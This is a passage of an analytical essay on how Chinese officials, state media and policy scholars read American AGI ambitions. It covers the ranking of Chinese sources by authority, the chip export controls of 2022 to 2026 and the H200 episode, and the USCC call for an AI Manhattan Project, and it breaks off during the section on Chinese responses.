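# How Chinese officials, state media and policy scholars read American AGI ambitions

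## Who speaks for China on American AI, and three ways to read American aims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. American companies are trying to build it, and American governments have come to treat the effort as part of a rivalry with China. In October 2022 Washington began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Senior American officials have since called AI a race their country has to win.

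Comments on these steps by Chinese officials, state media and policy scholars are the main public evidence of what people in Beijing think the United States wants from AI: to slow China down, to keep its lead, or to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The evidence is hard to interpret because a ministry spokesperson and a newspaper columnist may use the same angry phrase with very different authority, senior officials often don't name the country they are criticising, and the Chinese term for AGI has a second, more modest meaning.

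### Whose words carry weight

American analysts developed their method for ranking Chinese sources when they had little else to read. Miller, a former CIA specialist on China, traced it in his retrospective *Valedictory* to the wartime study of Nazi propaganda. If a regime controls its media, an analyst can infer from what appears in print what the leaders want people to hear. The weight of a comment depends on where its issuer stands in the hierarchy. Swaine (2021), in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, sorted sources on this basis into authoritative, semi-authoritative and non-authoritative, and other analysts still use the scale.

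Speeches by Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, carry the most authority. They show the line that everyone below him has to follow, but they are a poor guide to what the leadership has chosen to keep quiet. In 2021 Swaine looked for the slogan 东升西降 ("the East is rising and the West is declining") and found no public text that clearly quoted Xi using it, although Chinese scholars used it freely. Swaine therefore criticised Rush Doshi, an American scholar, for inferring the leaders' beliefs from academics. Then in January 2025 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a speech containing the slogan, which Xi had given in 2023 to new members of the Central Committee. Czin and Matthias pointed this out in *Occidental Fall* in February 2026. The speech doesn't prove that Xi thought so in 2021, but it shows that a leader's words can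 take about two years to become public.

Miller offers a reason for such gaps. China has long had internal (内部) publications with restricted circulation, where specialists argue before a decision, and public media that announce and explain the line afterwards. Foreigners mostly see the public media. These are worded so carefully and consistently that a change of wording can itself be evidence. For years they listed the "four modernizations" in exactly the same order, until February 1981, when industry moved ahead of agriculture.

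Statements by the government or the Party as a whole rank below Xi's, followed by Foreign Ministry statements, statements by the ministry's spokespeople, and their answers at daily briefings. The Commerce Ministry, which administers China's own export restrictions, deserves similar weight on trade and chips. A ministry statement shows the position China is prepared to defend in public. It is harder to tell whether the officials believe it, because they are also talking to foreigners. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* gives the example of Chinese officials at security conferences who call the United States the real provocateur in Asia, at least partly to divide it from its allies.

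In *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, an article's authority depends on its type. An editorial carries the Committee's authority. Pieces under the pen name Zhong Sheng (钟声), a pun on "voice of the centre", appear to come from the paper's international desk, and Swaine calls them quasi-authoritative. Swaine ranked them lower in another paper, quoted in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), as at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. These writers, too, have more than one audience. In 2025 they drew on American experts to attack American tariffs, which an analyst for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, took as an attempt to influence debate inside the United States.

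*Qiushi* publishes a wider range of writers than its reputation suggests. In 2025 it carried Xi's speech, an article by Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, and a piece on American populism by Peking University professor Wang Dong. Its website also reprints newspaper commentary. Readers therefore need the author's name to judge how authoritative a *Qiushi* piece is.

Foreign readers most often go wrong with *Global Times*. The tabloid belongs to *People's Daily* but has to support itself commercially, and in Miller's judgement nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. The Guardian nonetheless based a headline on one of its editorials, attributing to "state media" the advice that China should plan to take Taiwan by force. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such articles point to domestic pressure the government may be under and is choosing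 to allow, and that they show the limits of permitted debate. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, adds that the authorities have used the paper to send deliberately vague signals. That fits Miller's view, since a hint in a commercial tabloid is useful because no ministry has to stand by it.

Guancha (观察者网), a commercial news and commentary site, ranks no higher as an outlet, but an interview there can carry the speaker's authority. Swaine counted a July 2021 interview there as authoritative because it was with Le Yucheng, a vice foreign minister.

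It is harder to tell whether state-linked institutes speak for the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the in-house think tank of the Ministry of State Security, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the state's main research body. CICIR's articles contain arguments that officials have probably heard, but they aren't the ministry's verdict. Two CICIR researchers, Sun Chenghao in 2019 and Niu Xinchun in 2020, even used *Global Times* to dispute the fashionable thesis of Western decline. The Academy's staff are mostly scientists, so their comments are better evidence of how Chinese researchers rate a technology than of how Chinese leaders view Washington.

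Some university scholars advise officials and others only publish a lot, and as The Asan Forum observes, outsiders often can't tell which is which. Their views also go out of date. Da Wei, a well-connected specialist, wrote in 2019 that Washington had not yet designed any policy to contain China's development, but by 2023 Xi was accusing it of doing that. Scholars are most informative on questions that the leadership has left open. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes this point about the country's AI experts, who have considerable room to speak their minds until top-level policy settles and then generally avoid contradicting it.

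Technology media come last. Most are commercial, and Miller describes how commercial publishers look for whatever will sell without getting them banned. The Chinese term for this is "playing edge ball", after the table-tennis shot that just clips the edge of the table. Their reports can show which version of an American announcement reached Chinese engineers and investors, but not how the government interpreted it.

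Across the whole ranking, higher-ranking sources use milder wording, so the most quotable accusations tend to come from the people with the least authority. While Joe Biden was president, Chinese commentators wrote of America's "hegemonic decay". Czin and Matthias found that leaders and ministries did not go that far, and that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called export controls and tariffs "hegemonic bullying".

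### What Washington is supposed to want

Chinese accounts offer three main readings of American aims. On the containment reading, Washington wants a weaker China. On the hegemony reading, it wants to preserve its rank, with control over technology, rules and other countries' choices. On the decisive-advantage reading, it wants a lead in AI so large that rivals could neither reverse nor resist it. The table adds a fourth possibility, that talk of AGI is mostly salesmanship. The example sentences are invented.

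| Reading | What the US is after | Typical wording | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | China's weakness | 遏制 (contain), 围堵 (encircle), 打压 (suppress), "decoupling", "small yard, high fence" | "Washington blocks chip sales so that Chinese firms cannot train strong models." |
| Hegemony | America's own rank | 霸权 (hegemony), 科技霸权 (technological hegemony), 垄断 (monopoly), 霸权焦虑症 (hegemonic anxiety) | "Washington wants every country to depend on American models and obey American rules." |
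| Decisive advantage | An irreversible lead | 绝对优势 (absolute superiority), 绝对安全 (absolute security), a lead that nobody can undo | "Washington wants to reach AGI first, after which no one could catch up or refuse its demands." |
| Commercial hype | Investors' money | 炒作 (hype), 泡沫 (bubble), share prices, fundraising | "American executives promise AGI because the promise raises their share price." |

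Xi gave the containment reading its most authoritative wording in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression", as translated by Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023) in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*. Two weeks earlier an official report, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), which China Daily printed, had set out the hegemony reading, with a chapter on technology. That chapter also includes the containment reading, as it opens with the charge that the United States seeks to deter other countries' development. Its Chinese heading, in Kekenet's bilingual copy of *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), is 垄断打压的科技霸权, which combines "monopoly", "suppression" and "technological hegemony".

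So the vocabulary is only a first clue. A writer could put all three readings in one sentence: "By cutting off China's chips, the United States hopes to defend its hegemony and lock in a permanent lead." Here weakening China is the means, and hegemony and a permanent lead are the ends. It helps to ask what the writer thinks would satisfy Washington. If a weaker China would be enough, the writer has containment in mind. If Washington would want the same hold over Europe or India, the complaint is about hegemony. If the writer describes a moment after which the contest is over, the concern is decisive advantage. The difference matters because a government can hope to outlast containment or hegemony by building its own chips and finding partners, but it has little time for either if a rival is about to win for good.

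"Absolute superiority" needs care because the phrase is older than the AGI debate. Swaine's notes include a 2019 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, on America's pursuit of "absolute supremacy" and a 2016 one on "absolute security". Swaine cites the 2019 article in discussing the reach of the US Navy. China's State Council Information Office wrote in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) that "a certain country seeks absolute strategic superiority". That passage concerns armaments and alliances, and AI appears shortly afterwards as one of several fields with growing military uses. A Chinese author who calls an American aim "absolute" has met only half of the definition, which also requires the belief that the lead would last.

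Officials also accuse Washington of "overstretching national security" (泛安全化), meaning that it labels ordinary commerce and research a security threat. Officials who make this charge are calling security a pretext without saying what the US aims to achieve, so the charge is consistent with any of the three readings.

Unlike the other readings, the hype explanation places the motive with companies and their investors. Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist at Peking University, hinted at it in an interview when he connected the American story about AI with soaring technology shares (Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). This explanation is compatible with the other readings, because a government can sincerely act on a story that companies tell to raise money.

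### The two meanings of 通用人工智能

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", broadly capable software that need not rival a human mind. Its first two characters mean "general" in the sense of "usable for many purposes". An official who promises to develop 通用人工智能 may mean machines that equal people, or better tools for factories and hospitals.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters, even within one institution. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation of Zhu's interview that uses "general purpose AI" throughout. In a note, the translator explains that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, told Kuo, an interviewer for The Diplomat, that the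 Chinese and English terms are interchangeable. They cited thousands of Chinese documents that commonly give "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. They added that the Chinese term was proposed for the same concept by Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s.

The term's origin is weak evidence of what officials mean by it, since they can borrow a scientist's term and stretch its meaning. The bracketed "AGI" is better evidence, but only for the documents that contain it. Zhu's interview is a good reason not to apply either rule by habit. Zhu said that 通用人工智能 must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself, and make decisions based on values rather than being passively driven by data. This is much closer to AGI than to general-purpose software, and someone reading only the English could miss it.

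Readers have to infer the intended sense from context. The letters "AGI", a comparison with human ability, or a mention of superintelligence (超级智能, AI far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) suggests the stronger sense, while talk of adoption targets and industrial upgrading suggests the weaker one. The ambiguity is worst in texts about China's own plans. When a Chinese author describes an American company's goal or a proposal to Congress, the phrase usually translates an English original that readers can check.

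### "Certain countries"

Senior officials often criticise the United States without naming it. They write 个别国家 or 某些国家, which translators render as "individual countries", "certain countries" or "a certain country". Chinese nouns have no plural ending, so the translator chooses between singular and plural. Chen Yixin's article in *Qiushi* uses "certain major powers".

In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China's State Council Information Office described an unnamed country that keeps a massive nuclear stockpile, has withdrawn from arms control agreements, and has strengthened its alliances and deployed intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. Russia would fit the first two descriptions, but only the United States fits them all, and an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) identifies it as the target. The white paper also attacked a "small yard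 with high fences" mentality, which Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, recognised as a jab at the Biden administration's own slogan for technology controls. The white paper did, however, name the United States in a comparison of defence budgets.

This habit probably has practical reasons. It lets Beijing complain without starting a diplomatic quarrel, and lets other governments agree without openly siding against Washington. It also lets the leadership limit open criticism. The China Project reported a purported censorship order from January 2017 that barred unauthorised criticism of Donald Trump and required outlets to use only copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, on relations with the United States. It cautioned that such leaks are hard to authenticate.

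This is why Xi's remark of March 2023 drew so much attention. Wong and colleagues noted in The Wall Street Journal that Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public, and a report carried by Michigan Public (2023) called the remark a "rare explicit comment". The next day the foreign minister, Qin Gang, openly criticised Washington. Lower-ranking officials and commentators name the United States far more readily. Most of the accusations that name it therefore appear in commentary, and searching Chinese leaders' speeches for "United States" will miss many of the accusations they contain.

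## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Developers of the most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips they want. Washington can therefore slow a rival down by requiring a licence to sell the chips or the machines that make them. It has restricted sales to China this way since October 2022, extending the controls several times and partly relaxing them once. Chinese ministries have replied to nearly every step, and their replies help show whether Beijing's account of American aims has changed.

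### The Biden rules and Beijing's replies

The US Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, of chipmaking equipment and of related technical support. They also covered certain chips made anywhere in the world with American equipment, as China Daily reported. The official American reason was to prevent military uses of the technology. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) gave hypersonic missiles and AI as examples.

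Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded the next day, saying that Washington was acting "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony" and abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress" Chinese companies, The Independent reported. Later that month she also accused Washington of overstretching national security, in a Xinhua report carried by China Daily. The main official phrases were all in use within weeks of the first rules. Experts quoted in the newspaper were blunter, describing a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology".

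Five months later, in March 2023, Xi spoke of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" by Western countries. Applying the remark to the chip controls is a reasonable inference, but the official Chinese account of the meeting, which China Daily published as *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), mentions neither chips nor AI. Xi was reviewing the five years since the 2017 Party congress, and he listed Western pressure among several difficulties, including the pandemic and a weak economy. He did ask his audience, delegates from private business, to do more for China's technological self-reliance. The English summary on the same page omits the accusation, but RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported it in English.

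In October 2023 Washington tightened its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *All In* (2023), an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes the new package as more ambitious than the 2022 controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "unilateral bullying" and of constantly stretching the concept of national security, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023).

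The next large package followed on 2 December 2024. It extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 entries to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. The Commerce Ministry now accused the United States of "economic coercion" and of "saying one thing and doing another", in a Xinhua report that Beijing Review reprinted as *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024). The Foreign Ministry complained that Washington was "maliciously suppressing China's technology progress", as quoted in the trade journal WorldECR (2024).

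Four Chinese industry associations then issued coordinated statements urging companies to look for non-American chips. CSET translated the statements as *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions*. It notes that the Party controls all such associations, and it interprets the statements as reflecting the leadership's concerns. If that is right, Beijing was already steering buyers away from American chips a year before Washington offered to sell better ones.

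The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion rule of 13 January 2025, which applied worldwide. It let 18 close partners buy American AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and tightened the barriers around "countries of concern". The Foreign Ministry's response, published in English in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, was its fullest statement in the chip dispute of the view that the controls serve American hegemony. Guo said the United States was splitting the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy". He said the "real purpose" was to deny developing countries, including China, the right to make their own scientific progress, and he reported fears of "a new tech Cold War". Mo (2025), in *China voices opposition to US new export rules*, a China Daily report on the same briefing, uses "hegemony"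 instead of "supremacy".

Guo's description fits the structure of the rule quite well, since Washington was deciding how many advanced chips countries not involved in the dispute could buy. The claim about denying them scientific progress goes too far, because most of them could still buy American chips up to a limit.

Commentators further down the hierarchy sounded less alarmed. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules*, a Global Times report, quoted a manager at a Chinese data company who called the rule a "futile attempt". Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences accepted that restrictions might slow China in some areas, but thought it would eventually catch up or even take the lead. His prediction implies a long contest, in which losing a few years would hurt China without deciding the outcome.

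### The H200 decision and its aftermath

The Trump administration repealed the Diffusion rule in May 2025 and used chip licences as bargaining tools that year. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news service, described how permission to sell Nvidia's H20 became leverage in talks over tariffs and rare earths. The H20 was at the time the best Nvidia chip that Washington allowed into China.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge. The H200 still has much less processing power than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), Trump said that Xi had responded favourably. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary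 in favour of the change, lists further conditions: exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, and sellers had to check their buyers to prevent military use.

In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025*, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would let its companies buy the chips. Guo replied only that the ministry had noticed the reports and that China always advocates "mutual benefit through cooperation". Guo did not say whether China would allow the purchases, thank Washington, or mention hegemony or suppression.

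In the following months Beijing did much of the blocking itself. The day after the announcement, the consultancy Trivium China had already doubted that Beijing wanted the chips on a large scale (*China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips*, 2025). Washington moved to case-by-case licensing in January 2026 and eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. According to James, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay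 outside the mainland.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, two people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

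The day before, Washington had tightened the rules again by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the grounds that they could end up in Chinese hands. The rule's title refers to "remote access", which a Chinese company gets by renting computing power in a foreign data centre. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's response. Guo accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (enforcing its own law abroad) and of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries".

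### Did the vocabulary change?

China's stated position on chip export controls changed less than American policy did. From 2022 to 2026, China complained that the United States was suppressing it, abusing export controls and overstretching the concept of national security. In Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), Mao Ning called China's position "consistent" when reporters asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained H200s despite the controls. That is a fair description of its position on the controls themselves.

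Some apparent changes in official wording come from translators. The Commerce Ministry's reply to the November 2026 rule, printed in Chinese by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), contains the phrase 泛化国家安全概念. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) translates this as "generalized the concept of national security". Other official English texts use "overstretching" for the same complaint.

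The talk of hegemony faded. The Foreign Ministry spoke of hegemony in October 2022 and of "supremacy" in January 2025, but the ministries' main replies in 2026 contain neither. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry complained of "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). In November the ministry said Washington was departing from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted.

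Diplomacy is a likelier reason for the milder words than a changed view of American aims. Trump was just leaving for a summit in Shenzhen, and Beijing had a working arrangement with Washington to protect. The content of the new rule does not explain the change in tone, because the rule also interfered with other countries' purchases, which is what had provoked the talk of supremacy in 2025.

None of these official replies contains the decisive-advantage reading, although reporters twice asked the Foreign Ministry about American statements on staying ahead of China. In October 2022 an AFP reporter asked about an American statement that the United States would "prioritize maintaining an enduring competitive edge over the PRC". Mao Ning responded by criticising a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022*). At the briefing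 on the Diffusion rule, AFP asked about a speech in which Biden had said that China would never surpass the United States. Guo replied that relations had "remained stable on the whole" and did not address the claim.

### Cai Cuihong's three stages

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, discussed the changes in American policy in an August 2026 Guancha.cn interview, which Fudan published in English as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai divides the changes into three stages, one for each administration, and argues that all three administrations saw China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

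During Trump's first term, American officials focused on who might obtain a given technology. They treated particular companies and deals as security risks. The standard example is the telecoms company Huawei, which they put on the Entity List. In the Chinese original (观察者网's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026)), Cai calls this 科技竞争的安全化, the "securitization" of technology competition. AI was only one of several technologies involved.

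The Biden administration asked what limits a country's AI and looked for points it could control along the supply chain, from chip design and manufacturing through software tools and high-bandwidth memory to model training. In Cai's view, its target had expanded from single products to the entire process by which China develops frontier AI.

Cai argues that in Trump's second term the American aim has widened from keeping technology out of China to getting the rest of the world to use American technology. Cai cites the administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan*, which proposes exporting a complete American package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners. Cai describes this as a contest for dominance over the global AI ecosystem.

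In terms of the three readings, Cai's account moves from containment towards hegemony. It fits the main events, but it draws the boundaries between administrations too neatly. Biden's Diffusion rule already sorted most of the world by its access to American chips. The November 2026 rule, issued under Trump three months after the interview, closes off routes by which chips reach China, much as Biden's rules did. Cai partly acknowledges this, saying that allies and third countries have mattered since Biden. Each administration seems to have kept its predecessor's tools and added to them.

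### Why pressure might favour open models

Cai's best-known claim from the interview concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed and sell access to them. The interviewer had asked whether restrictions on Chinese models, which Washington was then considering in addition to the chip controls, would strengthen China's AI industry.

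Cai argues that chip controls make computing power scarce, which matters most if the contest is over who has the most capable model. Cai thinks the contest is increasingly also about how fast a capability spreads, how widely people use it, and whose software other developers build on. Chinese companies can compete on those terms with fewer chips. Cai's example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that combined low cost, open weights and competence at complex tasks while still trailing the best closed American systems. More pressure would give Chinese companies a reason to stop chasing those systems and compete through a worldwide community of open-model users. Cai believes Washington fears this shift most.

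In Cai's view, pressure is likely to raise costs at first, then prompt a search for domestic substitutes, and perhaps, only after a long time, lead to a jump in capability. But Cai also thinks pressure could leave China further behind if companies merely duplicate one another's work or settle for poor substitutes.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, made their own copies ("forks") of projects related to large language models. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. The paper suggests that developers who are unsure of their access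 to foreign chips and services place more value on models they can run and adapt themselves.

The effect is small in absolute terms, roughly one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and Jin and colleagues present it as an association. Other events may also have contributed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rules and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers, but not American ones, a reason to turn to open models. Beijing had also been promoting open-source software for years before the controls. The study makes Cai's mechanism plausible but does not show how much of China's turn to open models the controls caused.

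### "Small yard, high fence"

Biden officials denied that they were containing China. Their slogan, "small yard, high fence", meant that they would strictly control a few technologies that directly affect national security and leave other trade alone. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still called the approach "targeted" when her department announced the December 2024 package of export controls.

This defence has some merit. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia could still legally sell China a modified chip, the H800, and Jin and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models. A government set on "all-round" containment would hardly have left such a gap. But Washington closed the gap a year later, and Cai objects to the slogan because the yard kept growing as Washington added equipment, software and memory.

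American officials' statements of purpose are harder to reconcile with narrow aims. In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Unlike keeping chips out of weapons programmes, maximising a lead has no obvious stopping point, since anything that helps the other side catch up becomes a candidate for control. In a statement published by BIS, Raimondo also called the controls targeted while saying in the same sentence that they were meant to "impair the PRC's ability to indigenize" production of technologies that threaten American security. Washington was trying to stop China from learning to make these technologies itself, as well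 as from buying them.

The controls covered fairly few products, but those products have a wide range of uses. The same chips can train a translation system, a drug-discovery model or a targeting system. Both governments could therefore be sincere when American officials said they were restricting only a few items and Chinese officials replied that the restrictions held back a large part of their country's technological future. On AI, the containment reading describes the Biden controls well. Xi's "all-round" is a claim about American policy as a whole, and the chip rules alone are not enough evidence for it.

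Some American writers describe a more ambitious aim than the Chinese ministries alleged. The Brookings commentary argues that the 2023 and 2025 rules rested on the hope that delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first and give the United States a permanent, decisive advantage. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, likewise attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It cites a January 2025 Axios report, based on background talks with senior Biden officials, which concluded that the administration had planned all its moves to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch".

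These are reconstructions by writers who doubt that such a race makes sense, and the officials spoke anonymously. Wanting not to come second is also a weaker aim than wanting an irreversible lead. Still, given Sullivan's speech and the Axios interviews, the view that the later Biden rules sought a decisive advantage is at least as defensible as Beijing's preferred view that they sought hegemony.

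### Explaining the loosening

The United States offered to sell China the H200, a decision that Sullivan called "nuts" and described as "literally handing away our advantage". Chinese observers had to explain why an adversary would make such an offer if it simply wanted a weaker China.

Cai argues that Trump's departures from Biden's policies are "in no sense" a relaxation of the competition. The second Trump administration leaves more to the president's discretion and makes more commercial and political deals, so a restriction can become something to trade. Caixin's account of licences as leverage in trade talks is consistent with this. Cai also points to competing interests inside the United States. Nvidia worries that Chinese customers who cannot buy its chips will turn to Chinese suppliers sooner, and that it would then lose revenue and influence over technical standards. The Commerce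 Department shares part of that worry, while the Defense Department focuses on what the chips might do for China's armed forces. On this explanation, the controls loosened because one set of American interests had for the moment prevailed over another, not necessarily because of a grand strategy.

*Global Times* gave a patriotic version of the commercial explanation. One headline in March 2026 cited an expert who saw talk of capping H200 sales as a sign of American "anxiety over lack of sales". Another quoted an analyst who said that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. Headlines in that paper are poor evidence of what officials thought. Judging by the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, "optional" seems half right. Beijing was willing to do without Nvidia's chips, but Chinese technology companies wanted more than they could get.

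A more suspicious explanation is that Washington was selling chips to keep China dependent. The best evidence for this is American. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Sales of the H200 would make Huawei compete with American chips in its home market. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that, within a week of the announcement, Sacks conceded that Beijing had recognized this strategy and was "rejecting our chips". Sacks was relying on news reports, so China's import limits are better evidence of what its leaders were thinking. Reuters attributed the limits to a reluctance to rely more on American technology, and Beijing kept them in place while Chinese companies were short of computing power. Distrust of the product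 may also have contributed, since China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks, which the company denied.

The hegemony reading therefore explains the loosening better than the containment reading does. A country that wants others to depend on its technology has reason to sell them good chips while keeping the best for itself. But the hegemony reading is also hard to refute, because it can explain a ban and a sale equally well. A better test would be an American offer to sell China the advanced equipment it needs to make such chips itself, and Trump's H200 decision did not include that offer.

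## The call for an AI Manhattan Project, Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Besides using chip controls to slow a rival, Americans have proposed or launched large efforts to speed up their own AI development. Between November 2024 and November 2025, three of these efforts drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a government programme to build AGI. A group of companies announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The Trump administration then started the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.

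None of the three is a government programme to build AGI. The commission called for one but had no money or authority to create it. Stargate is privately funded. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme, but its goal is to speed up science. Chinese writers who treat the three as one effort describe a state project that did not exist, and at least one study written for a Chinese ministry did this.

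### What the commission asked for

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. It can only give advice. In November 2024 all twelve commissioners approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government project of this kind in a widely read essay that June.

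The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to provide the money. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The plan gave few other details. Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that it lacked specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

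The recommendation defines AGI inconsistently, as both "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and able to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is superintelligence. The American newsletter Obsolete criticized this in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The difference is large for a reader in Beijing, because a rival whose machines equal people is a strong competitor, while one whose machines far exceed them may be impossible to resist.

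The commissioners' reasons also went beyond ordinary competition. In the chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), they predicted that whichever country led in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where moving first brings an advantage. Kuiken told Axios that the United States had to be "the first mover" on AGI. This comes close to the decisive-advantage reading, stated plainly by an official American body. But the passage does not predict a lead that nobody could reverse, since the balance could tip back.

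Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections recommending an American race. It also reviewed the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which aims for a world-leading position by 2030 and an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. These are ambitious industrial targets, but they do not amount to a plan to build machines more intelligent than people.

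Kuiken argued in defence that the United States should expect to be surprised by China at any time and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that it had fallen behind. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave that argument some support. But Kuiken was still arguing for acting before the evidence was available, which a Chinese official could reasonably call overstretching national security.

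### A mild article and a quiet ministry

In late December 2024, Global Times published a response in English, *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). The article is much milder than its headline. Its unnamed author works at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, and writes that Washington wants to maintain America's global technological dominance and to gain economically from AGI, which would raise productivity and help the United States lead in growth for decades.

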